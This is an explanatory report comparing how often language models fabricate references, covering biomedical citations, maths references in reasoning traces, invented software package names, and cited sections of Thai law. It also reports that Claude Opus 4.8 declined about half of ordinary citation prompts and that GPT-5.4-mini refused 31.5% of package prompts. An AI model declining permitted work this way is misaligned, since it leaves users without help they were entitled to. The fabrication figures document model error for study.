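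The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. For the invented axolotl paper by Solberg and Amadi, for example, a model might give the correct title, journal, year and DOI but list the authors as "Solberg, Tanaka and Reyes". A likely reason is that other papers often shorten a long author list to "Solberg et al.", so the first author's name appears in far more text than the others. Niimi also found, in a test on computing papers, that GPT-4.1 learned first authors early.

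Some of the gap between the two Claude models may come from the scoring. Topaz and colleagues accepted a list that stopped early with "et al." as long as the names before it were right. A model that gives one name has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that gives six. If Opus 4.6 tended to stop sooner, it could score higher without being better at identifying coauthors.

### What Claude Opus 4.8 gained by declining

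Claude Opus 4.8 owed its low fabrication rate in the biomedical test mainly to declining so many prompts. Its 382 responses work out as follows:

- 199 declined
- 133 verifiable
- 11 partial matches
- 39 fabricated

The 39 fabricated references are 10.2% of all 382 responses but 21.3% of the 183 answers.

Claude Opus 4.8's refusals may have removed good references at about the same rate as fabricated ones, based on a rough comparison with Opus 4.6, which nearly always answered. If Opus 4.6 had declined 52.1% of its prompts at random, its fabrication rate would have fallen from 18.5% to about 8.9%, and its share of verifiable references from 77.6% to about 37.2%. Opus 4.8's actual figures were slightly worse on both counts, at 10.2% and 34.8%.

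This is only suggestive, because the two models may differ in what they know, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's rate is wide, from 6.3% to 14.4%. A direct test would be to make Opus 4.8 answer the prompts it declined and count how many of those references are real. For now, Opus 4.6 would be more useful to a writer who checks every reference, while Opus 4.8 would give fewer false references to someone who checks none.

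### Newer models that cite more

Son and colleagues found a large increase in citations while studying how models handle unsolved problems in mathematics. They gave 90 research-level problems to four pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer model, none of which had internet access. Software picked out everything that looked like a reference in each model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working on a problem), and an AI agent searched the web for each one.

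| Older and newer model | References per problem | Fabricated per problem | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2, K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

In every pair, the newer model fabricated more references per problem, but the fabricated share of all references rose in only two pairs. In the last pair, that share fell by a third, but the newer model still fabricated slightly more references because it cited many more overall. A typical fabricated reference was a paper on the probability that a random polynomial is stable, attributed to J. M. Anderson.

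Between the older and newer models, the share of references that were fabricated roughly doubled for DeepSeek and more than doubled for Kimi. The pooled rate nevertheless fell slightly, from about 19% for the four older models to 17% for the four newer ones. The older models' pooled rate is high mainly because the two Qwen models supplied most of their references.

Son and colleagues suggest that training with search tools caused the increase in citations. Developers now often train models to look things up and reward them for supporting claims with sources. A model could learn that a good answer cites papers, and keep citing them even when it has no search tool and has to make them up. The increase was large on research-level problems but nearly absent on school competition problems, so the models seem to cite papers mostly where a mathematician would.

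The idea is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. The newer models also differ from the older ones in size, training text and other parts of their training. To test the idea, a developer could train two copies of one model, one with search tools and one without, and then compare them with search switched off.

The counts probably also overstate how many fabricated references users see. They include references from the reasoning trace, which a chatbot may hide or shorten, and a longer trace can contain more references. The agent that searched for the references may also have marked some obscure but real papers as fabricated.

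### Invented software packages

Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, by name, and chatbots sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same roughly 40,000 prompts to five newer models in April 2026.

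The rate of invented names ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the earlier test, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best new model only matched it. In that earlier test, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models averaged 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the new test, had a rate of 4.80%, a large improvement on the earlier open-model average, although that average included many small models.

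The best models may have become slightly worse. Churilov first published higher rates, then cut them by about a fifth after checking every name against the live package registries. The largest correction removed names that were correct in the code but differed from the name used to install the package. The 3.59% rate for GPT-4 Turbo has not been corrected in this way. If it includes similar false alarms, GPT-4 Turbo's true rate was lower than any of the new models' rates.

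Refusals changed the ranking here too. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the prompts, so it had the highest rate per package name but the lowest rate per response, at 2.15%. The old prompts have been public since January 2025, so the new models may have trained on them, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

### Later training data and missing search

A newer model has usually learned from more recent text, so it may do better simply because it has seen more of the papers. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from better recall. This matters less in their study because they accepted any real paper, so an older model could cite an older one. Naboulsi avoided the problem by limiting the real works in the prompts to those published before 2023, early enough for every model in that study to have learned them.

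Access to real records, such as through web search, seems to make far more difference than replacing one model with its successor. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 32.7% of its responses when it supplied biomedical references from memory. When Alemohammad and colleagues gave the same model a list of 30 real computing papers to choose from, 0.36% of its citations matched nothing on the list. The two tests differed in subject and task, however.

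Many people now use chatbots that can search, and ChatGPT-5 fabricated only about 7% of its references on orthopaedic guidelines when it could search. Tests without search therefore probably overstate how many fabricated references users receive, and they can't measure improvements that come from searching more often. They are still a fair guide to what happens when a chatbot doesn't search or finds nothing useful.

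### The leading models of late 2026

None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. The closest newer result is from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions. In one part of the test, the models had to cite the relevant sections of law without a search tool, and the team then checked whether each section existed.

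The best models invented almost none of the sections they cited. All 6,157 sections cited by Claude Fable 5.1 exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. Some small open models still did very badly. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0%, and its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning invented 37.6%, compared with 44.3% for the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano, which is the same size as Lightning.

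A section of law is easier to cite correctly than a paper. Laws number their sections in order, so a model that knows the name of a long code can often guess a real section number. The errors fit this explanation. Across all 33 models, 82% of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and only 18% named a real law but a section it does not contain. A PMID is also a number, but it has to match the title cited with it.

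A model can also cite a section of law that exists but is the wrong one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues scored how closely each model's citations matched the sections the court had relied on, with 1 for a perfect match. From memory, no model scored above 0.60. This score overstates the error, because some of the extra sections the models cited were relevant law that the court had not needed. But nearly all the cited sections existed, so a fabrication rate would miss many of the wrong citations.

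This is strong evidence that some leading models now rarely invent at least one kind of source. It doesn't show how much they have improved, because the test includes no leading model from 2023 to 2025. Testing these models on the 69 biomedical passages would allow a comparison, since results already exist for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But other researchers can't easily do this, because Topaz and colleagues plan to publish their prompts and scoring program but are withholding the passages, which could identify the papers that printed fabricated references.
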